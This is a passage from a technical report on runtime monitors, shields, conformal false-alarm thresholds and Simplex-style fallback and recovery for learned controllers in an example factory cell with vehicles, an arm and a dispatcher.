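For the aisle, let $m$ be the distance V1 can still travel before it reaches the last point where it can start braking and stop short of the aisle. The requirement is that either $m > 0$ or V1 holds the claim. Without the claim, the robustness is $m$. If V1 is 2.1 m from the aisle at 1.2 m/s and needs 0.9 m to brake, $m$ is 1.2 m and falls to zero in one second unless V1 slows down. At that speed, a warning at $m = 0.3$ m comes a quarter of a second before the violation. Quantities with different units must be scaled before a formula combines them, because a minimum over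 metres and metres per second has no physical meaning.

Formulas about the future delay the monitor's verdict. The arm must stop within half a second and then stand still for two seconds, so a complete verdict takes 2.5 seconds. Yamaguchi and colleagues' library translates such formulas into equivalent ones about the past, which the monitor evaluates at the end of this period. If the arm is still moving after half a second, it has already broken the requirement, but the translated monitor reports this two seconds later, which is soon enough for a log but too late to be useful for stopping the arm.

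The library also has a variant of robustness that separates inputs from outputs. This helps with the parked cell, which satisfies the rule because no request ever arrives. Ordinary robustness may be well above zero in that case, but the variant is infinite, which means the run never tested the rule.

### Checking a shield's assumptions

*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes monitors from earlier work that detect when the environment no longer matches the assumptions of a proof. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, justify such monitoring by pointing out that developers often cannot wait for good operating data, so the safety argument has to start from weaker evidence.

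*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, because it could ignite the gas. The shield is built on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

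Their software checks the assumptions at every step. After a violation, it pauses the agent, rewrites the assumption to fit what happened, and looks for a new shield. It weakens the requirements only if no such shield exists. In the mine pump and an Atari game, they report near-optimal reward and perfect compliance with the logical rules. That compliance is less impressive because the software may relax the rules. In a factory, a person should approve any relaxed requirement before the cell restarts. The pause must also be safe, and pausing the agent is unsafe while a mine is flooding.

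An alarm raised only when an assumption fails may come too late, just as a switch to a stricter shield can. If V1's shield tolerates one missed braking command, the response should begin after the first miss, while the guarantee still holds. The brake monitor has a gap between 0.75 and 0.7 m/s² for the same reason. It also needs a scheduled test stop, because V1 seldom brakes fully in normal operation.

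### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can write a formula for every situation absent from training. The alternative is a score for how unusual the present input is.

Distance measures compare the input with stored examples of normal operation. The simplest score is the distance to the nearest example. The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the normal data:

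$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Suppose part weight and the arm's motor current normally rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, $D$ is about 1.5. If the weight is 1.5 above and the current 1.5 below, perhaps because the arm dropped the part, $D$ is about 6.7, although each reading alone is ordinary.

Ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs by disagreement instead. Engineers train, say, five copies of a network from different random starting points and compare their outputs. The input is probably familiar if the copies command speeds between 0.48 and 0.52 m/s, and probably unfamiliar if the speeds range from 0.1 to 0.8 m/s. But all five copies were trained on the same data, so they can agree on a wrong speed.

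Both scores measure how unfamiliar a situation is, not how dangerous it is. Two vehicles heading for the aisle from opposite ends may score as entirely familiar, while a harmless change in the hall's lighting scores as unfamiliar.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

A score needs a threshold, and conformal prediction derives one from data without assuming any particular distribution. The engineer records $n$ successful runs that the detector did not train on and takes the highest score in each. For a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold $q$ is the $k$-th smallest of these $n$ values, with

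$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

A new successful run with highest score $s_{new}$ then satisfies

$$P(s_{new} \le q) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 99 runs and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the 95th smallest value. If the new run comes from the same source as the others, then by symmetry its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states this guarantee for a robot monitor, where the chance of one or more false alarms during a successful run is at most $\alpha$, provided that the distribution has not shifted.

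The guarantee does not cover failures, so a detector that never raises an alarm meets it. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and it requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ successful runs, which is 999 for a limit of 0.1%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which lets the threshold vary during a task, omits the small-sample correction and so treats its error level as approximate.

The symmetry argument needs exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration runs and the new run would not change their joint probability. Disruptions break this assumption, and they are also when the cell most needs a monitor. When M1 fails, the dispatcher sends different jobs, the arm takes different paths, and every score may rise together. The true false-alarm rate could then be 5% or 90%, and the calculation can't show which. A shift can also lower the scores, for instance if a frozen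 camera keeps delivering the same ordinary image.

One remedy is to assume a limit on how far the distribution can shift and enlarge the margin accordingly. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies this to predicted robustness values. With a coverage target of 80%, only the enlarged margin reached the target under a shift. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) obtains a bound of the same kind for requirements that also involve space:

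$$\rho(\text{actual run}) \ge \rho(\text{predicted run}) - \tilde C$$

The guarantee holds with high probability if the shift stays within the assumed limit. Engineers can estimate that limit for gradual wear, but they can hardly do so for a kind of breakdown that has never happened.

### Detection rates on a real robot

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested several failure-detection scores on a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. The robot usually failed by dropping a cable. Their own detector is a world model, a network that predicts the next camera images and joint positions from recent ones. They trained it only on normal runs and used the uncertainty of its predictions as the score. They set each score's threshold so that 85% of normal runs passed.

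| Score | Normal runs passed | Failures detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model, uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| World model, prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Probability under a model of normal data | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| Distance to the nearest normal example | 80.7% | 55.2% |
| Smoothness of the movement | 64.7% | 25.3% |
| Random score | 55.3% | 25.7% |

The gap between the learned models and simple distance is large enough to take seriously, but the paper's headline advantage of 3.8 percentage points over the next-best method is too small. The test contained only nine failures and seven normal runs, so a single failure accounts for 11 points. The results are averaged over 32 ways of splitting the normal runs, but the nine failures are the same each time.

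The smoothness score passed only 64.7% of normal runs, against a target of 85%. Ward and colleagues attribute such gaps to the small number of runs and say their data violate exchangeability. A technician steered the robot remotely, so the results do not yet cover a learned policy. More encouragingly, in one example the uncertainty rose rapidly while the grippers still held the cable, before it fell.

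Detection speed needs to be reported alongside both rates. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measures it as the time of the first alarm divided by the length of the longest run, and warns that a detector can score well on this measure by raising an alarm at the start of every run.

### Eighty-six false alarms a day

Rates that look good in a paper can be intolerable in a factory. A monitor that checks the dispatcher once per second makes 86,400 decisions a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per decision, it causes

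$$86{,}400 \times 0.001 \approx 86$$

needless fallbacks a day. If each one costs two minutes, the cell loses almost three hours. Suppose a real hazard occurs once a week and the monitor detects 95% of them. Only about one alarm in 640 is then real, and the operators will soon stop believing the monitor. To keep needless fallbacks to one a day, the rate has to be about 0.001%.

A per-run false-alarm rate gives a similar result. Ward and colleagues' best detector flagged about 12% of normal runs. If runs were 90 seconds long and back to back, that would mean almost five false alarms an hour.

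The standard way to reduce false alarms is to require several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, two consecutive false alarms would have a probability of one in a million and occur about once every 12 days. Errors are seldom independent, though, because a reflection that confuses a camera is usually still there a second later. Engineers therefore have to measure the rate of double alarms on recorded shifts. Another option is to grade the response, so that a doubtful score only slows the arm and a stop requires stronger evidence.

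### A timing budget

Waiting for a second alarm takes time that the cell may not have. Suppose a pallet falls 2.1 m in front of V1, which is moving at 1.2 m/s and needs 0.9 m to brake. Everything before the brakes act has to fit into

$$t_{sense} + t_{detect} + t_{decide} + t_{actuate} \le \frac{D - d_{brake}}{v} = \frac{2.1 - 0.9}{1.2} = 1.0 \text{ s}$$

If the monitor runs once per second and needs two alarms, detection alone can take two seconds, and V1 hits the pallet. At ten checks per second, the budget works:

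| Step | Longest time |
| --- | --- |
| Age of the sensor reading | 0.10 s |
| Two consecutive alarms | 0.20 s |
| Decision and message to the drive | 0.10 s |
| Delay before the brakes act | 0.10 s |
| Total | 0.50 s |

The faster monitor also makes ten times as many decisions, so at the same false-alarm rate per decision it produces ten times as many single false alarms. Every entry must be a worst case, measured while the network and computers are busy. Smoothing also adds delay. Ward and colleagues average each score over the latest 50 values, weighting recent ones more. This window would span more than five seconds at nine scores per second, a rate all their methods exceeded.

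Safety laser scanners involve the same compromise. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction to safety certificates by a German research institute, gives the response time of a scanner as

$$t_0 = (t_s + t_i)\,n + t_p$$

where $t_s$ is the time per scan, $t_i$ an allowance for interference, $n$ the number of scans that must agree, and $t_p$ the processing time. With 30 ms per scan, no interference allowance and 35 ms of processing, two scans take 95 ms and 16 scans take 515 ms. Requiring more scans makes the scanner less sensitive to brief disturbances, but a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.15 m in the first case and 0.82 m in the second.

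### What one monitor cannot see

Suppose the cell controller restarts with an empty record and gives the aisle to both vehicles. Each vehicle's monitor receives a valid grant and then observes its own vehicle entering, so neither monitor reports a violation, although the vehicles are about to meet. Only a monitor that receives information about both vehicles can detect the error.

A local monitor can also raise a false alarm by treating what it cannot observe as false. In Catta and colleagues' simulated smart home, the coffee machine must start when the residents get up. The monitor for this rule has no access to the coffee machine, so it reports a violation even though the coffee is brewing. A more careful monitor reports that it lacks the information. Monitors in their system can also exchange observations, which uses bandwidth. On 10,000 randomly generated formulas, monitors that shared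 observations reached a verdict on 9,020, compared with 5,760 for monitors that did not. Results on random formulas are weak evidence about factories, where engineers can list the observations each rule needs and send them to its monitor.

Another approach is to check a joint model of the robots, as Liu and Li (2024) do for learning robots in a warehouse in *Runtime Verification-Based Safe MARL for Optimized Safety Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems*. Their software models the robots as players in a game and searches for a sequence of events that breaks a requirement. If it finds one, it refines the model and searches again. Training then limits the expected cost of unsafe behaviour. This approach can reveal conflicts that no single robot could observe, but it verifies the model, so a separate monitor still has to check that the real robots follow it. One of the verified formulas also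 requires the robots to *eventually* reach a state labelled safe. A requirement that the vehicles *always* stay apart needs the operator $\mathbf{G}$, whatever the label means in their model.

### Clock error and missing messages

A monitor that combines reports from several machines has to put them in order. Suppose V1 reports leaving the aisle at 10.00 s and V2 reports entering it at 10.03 s. If their clocks may differ by up to 0.05 s, V2 may have entered before V1 left.

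*Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) treats two events as ordered only if their timestamps are at least the maximum clock difference apart. The monitor then checks every order that remains possible and returns "true" if all of them satisfy the requirement, "false" if all violate it, and "unknown" otherwise. The verdict for the two vehicles is "unknown". Logging the grant numbers can settle such cases, because if the controller issued V2's grant after V1 left, V2 must also have used it after V1 left.

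Exact monitors are slow because the number of possible orders grows quickly. The approximate monitor examines a larger, simpler set of behaviours that includes all the real ones. Its definite verdicts remain correct, but it returns "unknown" more often, in which case the exact monitor can take over. In many experiments it was up to a million times faster. The case studies were a drone swarm and a water distribution system. The method assumes reliable agents and one central monitor.

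Message loss needs separate treatment. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (2017) allows message delays without an upper limit, so no time-out can distinguish a lost message from a late one. The monitor can still use sequence numbers to detect that a message is missing, then consider every value it might have contained. If V1 was outside the aisle throughout, V2's missing position does not affect the verdict. If V1 was inside, the verdict is unknown, and the cell should respond as it would to a violation. A message that arrives later can correct the log, but the cell cannot wait for it before responding.

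### Certificates that depend on conditions

The monitors described so far exchange observations, whereas Fraunhofer's conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) let components exchange conclusions. Schneider and Trapp described how to specify ConSerts and evaluate them during operation. Each certificate uses AND and OR gates to connect the guarantees a component can give, its demands on other components, and the runtime evidence it gathers itself. *WAP* (2021) stresses that experts or authorised bodies should issue a ConSert, like an ordinary certificate, only after a strict manual check of the safety argument, so the software selects among arguments that people have already approved.

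When somebody assembles or rearranges the cell, software checks the certificates to see whether every demand has a matching guarantee. During operation, small monitors evaluate which of those guarantees currently hold.

Fraunhofer IESE works through a bin-picking cell in which a person brings boxes to a robot. The workspace guarantees a time during which nobody can reach the robot, and the robot demands enough time to stop. The guaranteed time is

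$$t = \frac{S - S_{LS}}{1600 \text{ mm/s}}$$

where $S$ is the size of the scanner's zone and $S_{LS}$ is the part of it that the scanner's response time, tolerances and allowance for reaching use up. Suppose the zone is 2.5 m, the scanner is 300 mm above the floor, which gives a reaching allowance of 1,080 mm, and its tolerance is 65 mm. With two scans, $S_{LS}$ is about 1.3 m, and $t$ is 0.75 s. Subtracting 0.05 s for the network leaves 0.70 s. If the robot needs 0.6 s at full speed and 0.25 s at reduced speed, it may run at full speed. If a technician sets the scanner to 16 scans because of dust, only 0.28 s remains, and the robot has to slow down. Nobody has to remember that the two settings are connected.

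The same scheme can include health monitoring. A certificate can require that messages arrive within 5 ms, and the generated code treats unknown evidence as false. Each monitor takes a majority vote over recent samples, which filters out brief errors but adds delay to the timing budget. A guarantee also needs an expiry time, because "nobody can reach the robot for 0.70 s" no longer applies a second later.

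Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos generated runtime monitors automatically and tried them on a robot-assisted manufacturing task. They present this as a demonstration of feasibility. Fraunhofer IESE says the code is short enough to review by hand, at about 150 fixed lines plus ten for each element of the certificate. The published example runs on the first version of ROS, which the institute says is unsuitable for safety-critical use, and nobody can yet validate the compilation step.

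The certificates also have to form a graph without cycles. The method therefore suits the chain from scanner to workspace to robot, but it cannot directly express the aisle contract, because the promises in that contract are circular. The engineer would have to certify the contract as a whole and present the aisle to the rest of the cell as one component with a single guarantee.

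## Falling back to a safe mode and returning to learned control

A monitor's alarm helps only if something simpler can take control in time. For each agent in the example cell, engineers have to decide what takes over, how late the switch can happen and when the learned policy may resume control.

### The Simplex architecture

Most such designs follow the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. The advanced controller, which is the learned policy in the example cell, performs well but is unverified. The baseline controller is simple enough to verify. The decision module checks the advanced controller's commands and switches to the baseline controller when necessary.

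Lui Sha, who developed Simplex, illustrates the principle with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). In his example, a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one is not. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change them, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

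Commands to a machine are harder to check, because the right command may be unknown. The decision module therefore checks only whether the baseline controller could still keep the system safe after the command is carried out. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup control laws come from the older 747. The 777's normal, more complex software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the backup can handle.

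The baseline controller can be far less capable than the advanced one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system whose backup is a single predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre. V1's baseline controller might only brake.

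The baseline controller and the decision module must keep running when the advanced controller fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design does not cover an operating system crash that stops them too. In the example cell, the baseline controller and the decision module should run on separate hardware from the neural network, and V1 should brake if the decision module's regular signal stops.

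### The recoverable set and the late switch

The decision module needs to know from which states the baseline controller can keep the system safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this recoverable set $R$ as the largest set of states for which

$$s \in R \Rightarrow f(s, \beta(s)) \in R, \qquad R \cap U = \emptyset$$

Here $\beta(s)$ is the baseline controller's command, $f$ gives the next state and $U$ contains the unsafe states. The decision module has to switch before a command takes the system out of $R$.

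Suppose V1 drives towards a pallet at its top speed of 1.2 m/s, where it needs 0.9 m to brake. If the decision module checks every 0.25 s, V1 covers 0.3 m between checks, so the module should switch to the baseline controller if the pallet is less than 1.2 m away at a check. If the switch comes at 0.8 m, the baseline controller brakes as designed, but V1 still hits the pallet at 0.4 m/s. The proof about the baseline controller remains correct, but it covers only states in $R$.

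A shield's winning region contains every state from which some controller could stay safe. For the same model and safety property, $R$ can be smaller because it depends on one particular fallback. If V1's fallback can only brake, $R$ leaves out states from which V1 could avoid the pallet only by steering. A more capable fallback can therefore let the learned policy keep control for longer.

The dispatcher also has a recoverable set. If its fallback is to finish the jobs already started, $R$ contains the states from which all of them can finish. With a working buffer, the action mask's limit of two job tokens keeps the cell inside this set. Once the cell is deadlocked, replacing the learned dispatcher with a better rule will not free it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each system.

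### Retraining, runtime checks and a test on a real robot

Phan and colleagues use the time in fallback to improve the neural network. While the baseline controller drives a simulated rover, software records what the network would have done and retrains it with a large penalty for unrecoverable commands. The baseline controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. After about 71,000 updates, the team tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points. It would have triggered a takeover in 8 of them, down from 100 before retraining, and it reached the target in 970, up from 865.

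A factory should be cautious about retraining during operation, because that replaces the policy engineers tested. Retraining offline from the logs is safer, and the logs should include rejected commands. In the team's pendulum task, policies trained only on the corrected commands still proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while policies penalised for their own bad proposals never did.

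*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the baseline controller in advance by checking safety during operation. This allows more capable fallbacks, including neural networks, but the checks have to finish on time.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) did most of the computation at design time. They calculated recoverable sets for two path-following controllers, which took about 100 minutes each, and used the sets to keep a delivery robot within 1 m of its path. They inverted the main controller's steering commands to provoke takeovers.

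In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations as the proof, predicting one control step of 0.05 s ahead was enough. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. The real robot behaved differently, because the equations leave out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration:

| How far ahead the decision module predicted | Largest deviation of the real robot |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
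| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

The team found the longer prediction times by experiment, so measurements replace proof as the evidence for the real robot. In a final test, the decision module protected a neural network trained on human driving, using a prediction time of 0.6 s, and the largest deviation in three runs was 0.41 m. This is encouraging, but three runs give little evidence of how often the protection would fail. The results on computing time are stronger. A decision took 0.03 ms on average and at most 4.13 ms of the 50 ms control period.

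At 0.5 s, violations occurred only when the system could use both backup controllers. Jäger and colleagues trace them to a direct switch to the faster controller during a takeover. Switching between backup controllers therefore needs its own check, even if each is safe when started from the right state.

### A ladder of fallbacks for the example cell

The engineer can arrange several fallbacks from mild to severe, each with its own requirements, because stopping everything after each doubtful reading would make the cell useless.

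| Fallback | What happens | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduced speed | The learned policies stay in control, but the vehicles drive at no more than 0.6 m/s and the arm moves at half speed | The policies still work at low speed, and parts can still meet their time limits |
| Fixed dispatching rule | "Earliest due date first" replaces the learned dispatcher | Current records and a working action mask |
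| Draining | No new jobs start, and the parts in process finish | Every part can still finish |
| Holding position | The arm and vehicles move to a suitable place and wait with their drives on | Working position control and a clear path to that place |
| Stop | The safety PLC brings the equipment to a stop and cuts torque | Working safety hardware and brakes, but no cooperation from the policies |

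The decision module should choose the mildest fallback whose requirements are met. If the dispatcher's records are out of date, the cell should pause until sensors have located the parts, because a fixed rule that uses the same records would be no better. If a person steps in front of the arm, the safety PLC stops the arm at once, whatever the decision module has chosen.

The action mask must stay on when the fixed rule is in control. "Earliest due date first" can fill both machines and the buffer just as a neural network can, because it ranks parts by due date alone, regardless of where each part goes next.

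Agents can also be at different levels. A vehicle with a dirty scanner window can slow down while the dispatcher operates normally. Slowing V1 from 1.2 to 0.6 m/s cuts its braking distance from 0.9 to about 0.23 m, which enlarges its recoverable set. But V1 then spends twice as long in the aisle, so the dispatcher needs to allow for later deliveries.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop:

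| Category | Method | Use in the example cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Remove power immediately | The arm's drive no longer responds, so only the brakes can stop it |
| 1 | Brake under control, then remove power | The arm slows along its path before a technician enters |
| 2 | Brake under control and leave power on | The arm waits for a late vehicle |

According to Schneider Electric, the manufacturer's risk assessment and the machine's functional requirements determine which stop categories the machine needs. The drive maker JVL explains that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1 and must override all other functions in every operating mode. Holding position is normally a category 2 stop, so it cannot serve as the emergency stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes its category 2 stop as keeping the robot on its trajectory, which helps if the arm is carrying a part between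 two machines.

A category 0 stop is the most direct, but not necessarily the fastest. Without a brake, an axis coasts after it loses power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the zone until it stops. A category 1 stop avoids this coasting if the drive works. However, the same document notes that the controlled braking in its category 1 stop is not safety-relevant, so designers should not count on the shorter braking distance unless a safety-rated function monitors the braking.

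### When stopping does harm

Suppose the aisle is also the escape route from the bench, and a fire alarm stops every vehicle. If V1 is halfway through, it blocks the way out. Letting V1 drive on to the end while V2 stays outside would be better, but V1's scanner would stop it in front of the people trying to leave. Better software alone therefore cannot solve this. The plant needs a second escape route, or enough room for a person to get past a stopped vehicle.

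Now suppose M2 is a furnace and its part must come out after 20 minutes. If the dispatcher fails, the arm should unload the furnace and then hold position. If a person is in the arm's workspace, the arm has to stop anyway, and the part may be lost. Where an overheated part could start a fire, the furnace needs its own safety function to shut off the heat, because the arm may not arrive.

A stopped arm can also keep a person's hand trapped, because the brakes hold the arm in place. The designer has to provide a way to release the arm or push it back without restarting the program.

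Phan and colleagues describe a similar limit in their second case study, an insulin pump. The baseline controller can turn the pump off but cannot take back an excessive dose, so the switch to it has to happen while blood sugar is still well above the dangerous level. Likewise, the decision to unload the furnace has to come early enough for the arm to finish before the part overheats.

### One vehicle's stop and another's plan

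A fallback that is safe for one agent can endanger another. Suppose V2 follows V1 across the open floor outside the aisle, both at 1.2 m/s, with 0.5 m between them. A pallet lies 1.0 m ahead of V1. V1 can stop in 0.9 m, but V2 carries a heavy load and needs 1.2 m. If both brake now, they stop 0.2 m apart. If V1 brakes now but V2 drives on for another 0.25 s before braking, V2 hits V1.

Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, short for multi-agent model predictive shielding, present an algorithm for such cases. A central computer repeats these steps in every control period:

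1. Assume that every agent executes its learned command for one period.
2. Simulate that period, and then simulate all agents following their fallbacks until they are at rest.
3. If the simulation is safe for every agent, send the commands for the first period.
4. Otherwise, replace the learned command of each agent for which it is unsafe with that agent's fallback command, and return to step 2.
5. If step 4 has no learned command left to replace among the endangered agents, switch all agents to their fallbacks.

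For the two vehicles, the computer needs three rounds:

| Round | V1's next command | V2's next command | Simulated result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Drive on | Drive on | V1 hits the pallet |
| 2 | Brake | Drive on | V2 hits V1 |
| 3 | Brake | Brake | Both stop, 0.2 m apart |

The arm is not involved, so it keeps working. A simpler design that treats the cell as one system would stop the arm too.

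The safety proof is by induction. The system starts in a state from which all agents can safely follow their fallbacks, and the algorithm sends a set of commands only if this will still be true one period later. Switching all agents to their fallbacks is therefore always a safe last resort.

Zhang and colleagues tested three and four simulated robots among three or four obstacles, averaging the results over 500 episodes. In the most crowded setting, an unprotected robot got through an episode safely less than half the time. Both MAMPS and the simpler design that switches all robots at once prevented all violations, but robots under MAMPS reached their goals far more often, in many cases by a factor of about ten. Three robots under MAMPS did nearly as well as unprotected ones, but four did much worse, probably because they interrupted one another more, which is a concern for a plant with dozens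 of vehicles.

The proof assumes that the computer observes the complete state and that the robots move exactly as the model predicts. Even better brakes can break the second assumption. If new brakes stop V1 in 0.65 m instead of 0.9 m, V2 hits it even though both start braking at the same time. The engineer should therefore simulate the shortest possible stop for the vehicle in front and the longest for the one behind. No model predicts a pedestrian's movements this precisely, so the vehicles still need their scanners. The method also treats a stopped vehicle as safe indefinitely, but a stopped vehicle can block an escape route.

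*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives each robot its own baseline controller and decision module instead of using a central computer. For every pair of neighbours, the method splits the limit on their joint motion into two halves, and each robot's baseline controller stays within its own half. A robot switches to its baseline controller if the worst possible commands from it and its neighbours could make the state unrecoverable within one step.

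In a 50-second simulation of 15 robots, none came too close to another, and they spent 2.47% of the time in fallback. The same controller without protection produced several violations. The simulation used a single starting arrangement, so the share of time in fallback may be higher in other cases. The proof requires every robot to run the method and to measure its neighbours accurately. If V2's drive ignores its commands, V1's half of the limit is not enough.

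*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule from its assumptions about the others. Under such a rule for the aisle contract, V1 would fall back when it could no longer rely on V2 or the cell controller to meet their guarantees.

### Returning to learned control

In the original Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues note, the advanced controller stayed off until somebody re-enabled it by hand. This is sensible after a serious fault, but too slow if V1 has only braked briefly for a pallet. For the example cell, a suitable procedure is:

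1. **Clear the cause.** An alarm that has gone quiet is not enough, since a loose cable may work again for a minute.
2. **Re-estimate the state.** Sensors locate every part and vehicle, and the software discards commands and aisle grants from before the fault. If the policy has an internal memory, the software resets it.
3. **Check the re-entry condition.** The state must be well inside the recoverable set, with a larger margin than the one that triggered the switch.
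4. **Obtain authorisation where required.** V1 may resume by itself after a brief slowdown. After a safety stop with somebody in the cell, a deadlock or a fault of unknown cause, a person should confirm that the cell is clear. Resetting the stop should only permit a restart, which then needs a separate command.
5. **Return in stages.** The learned policy first computes commands that nobody executes, then controls the equipment at reduced speed, and finally at full speed.

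The larger margin prevents rapid switching. With a single threshold, V1 would brake until it was just inside the permitted region, accelerate, cross the threshold and brake again, perhaps several times a second. The repeated braking wears the brakes, can shift the load and forces every vehicle behind V1 to react.

Phan and colleagues' rover has a stricter condition for returning to learned control than for leaving it. At full speed, the baseline controller takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. It gives control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. Their other systems simulate the learned policy and return control only if it would not trigger another takeover for some time. Mehmood and colleagues' system similarly checks one step ahead before leaving learned control and several steps ahead before returning to it.

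A minimum time in fallback also helps. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses one to let the robot stabilise before learned control resumes. However, an extra margin is not always necessary. Jäger and colleagues varied their margin in simulation and found no systematic effect, though their robot already had to return to a region well inside the recoverable set.

None of these measures helps if the policy regains control every ten minutes and repeats the same mistake. The decision module should therefore count takeovers by cause. If the same cause leads to, say, three takeovers in an hour, the module should keep the fallback in control until an engineer has investigated.

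### A jammed buffer, minute by minute

Suppose the buffer fails while jobs A and B are on M1 and M2, each due to move to the other machine. Both started at 9:56 and take ten minutes per operation. To recover from the resulting deadlock, the arm has to temporarily put one part somewhere other than M1 or M2.

The handover point is free, but half-finished parts are not normally allowed there because a vehicle might carry one away as if it were finished. The engineers have therefore prepared a recovery program that uses the handover point only while both vehicles stay in place.

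| Time | Event | Mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:03 | The buffer's clamp jams. The cell controller searches the remaining moves, finds none that finish both jobs, and calls a technician. V2 leaves the aisle with its raw part, and V1 waits at its parking place. | No new jobs; vehicles hold |
| 10:06 | Both operations end. Neither part can leave its machine. | Deadlock; arm holds |
| 10:08 | From outside the arm's workspace, the technician checks that the handover point is empty and both vehicles are still, then authorises the recovery. | Arm holds |
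| 10:09 | The arm moves A to the handover point. | Recovery program at reduced speed |
| 10:10 | The arm moves B to M1, which starts B's second operation. | Recovery program |
| 10:11 | The arm moves A to M2. The vehicles may drive again. | Draining |
| 10:21 | Both jobs have finished, and V1 begins to collect the parts. | Draining |
| 10:24 | The cell is empty. The arm makes a category 1 stop, and the technician locks off its power and enters to repair the clamp. | Stop |
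| 10:34 | The technician leaves, resets the stop and gives a separate start command. | Arm holds |
| 10:36 | Sensors confirm that both machines and the buffer are empty. The controller restores both job tokens from this count and tests the clamp. | State check |
| 10:38 | New A and B jobs start. The learned dispatcher proposes moves, but nobody executes them. | Fixed rule with action mask |
| 10:58 | Both jobs have finished, and the records matched the sensors throughout. The technician authorises the learned dispatcher. | Learned control |

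By 10:03, the cell had already left the recoverable set for draining, so that fallback could not have worked. The early search gave the technician three minutes' notice, whereas a time-out would have started only after the machines went idle.

A and B would have finished at 10:16 without the jam, so the deadlock delayed them by about five minutes. If there had been no free place within the arm's reach, both parts would have waited for the repair or for somebody to lift one out by hand.

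## Testing the wrapper under disruption

The jammed buffer was an easy failure to handle because the cell controller detected the coming deadlock at once, the handover point was free and every sensor worked. Tests also have to establish what the cell does when conditions like these don't hold, and how often the result could be harmful.

### Six stages from model to plant

| Stage | What is real | What it can show | What it cannot show |
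| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model checking | Nothing: software searches every state of a model | No sequence of modelled events breaks the requirement | Whether the model matches the cell |
| Simulation | The trained policies and the wrapper's software | Behaviour and throughput over thousands of shifts | Effects missing from the simulator |
| Fault injection | The same, with deliberate faults | Whether the wrapper handles each chosen fault | Faults that nobody chose |
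| Hardware in the loop | The controllers and network, connected to a simulated plant | Timing, restarts and lost messages | Friction, wear and people's behaviour |
| Advisory operation | The whole plant, which still follows its old rules | Unsafe proposals and false alarms on real data | What the plant would have done under the learned policies |
| Limited release | Everything, with few products and at reduced speed | How the plant responds to learned commands | Rare failures |

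Testing starts with the cheap, harmless tests, and later stages replace simulated parts with real ones. Only model checking covers every combination of events, and it is limited to the events included in the model.

Advisory operation, often called shadow mode, gives the first realistic count of false alarms. However, the learned dispatcher only makes recommendations in situations that the old rule creates. If the old rule never starts jobs A and B together, a month of advisory operation will include no swaps through the buffer.

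### The disruption matrix

For fault injection, the engineer lists single faults and pairs of faults, and varies when each one happens. Part of the matrix for the example cell might look like this:

| Disruption | Timing to vary | Required response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M1 fails with a half-finished part inside | Start, middle and end of the operation | No new job starts until M1 works again |
| The buffer fails while empty | Before and after both machines are busy | The mask withdraws a job token, or the recovery program runs if none is left |
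| V1 stops in the aisle | Entrance, middle and exit | V2 stays out until a technician releases the claim |
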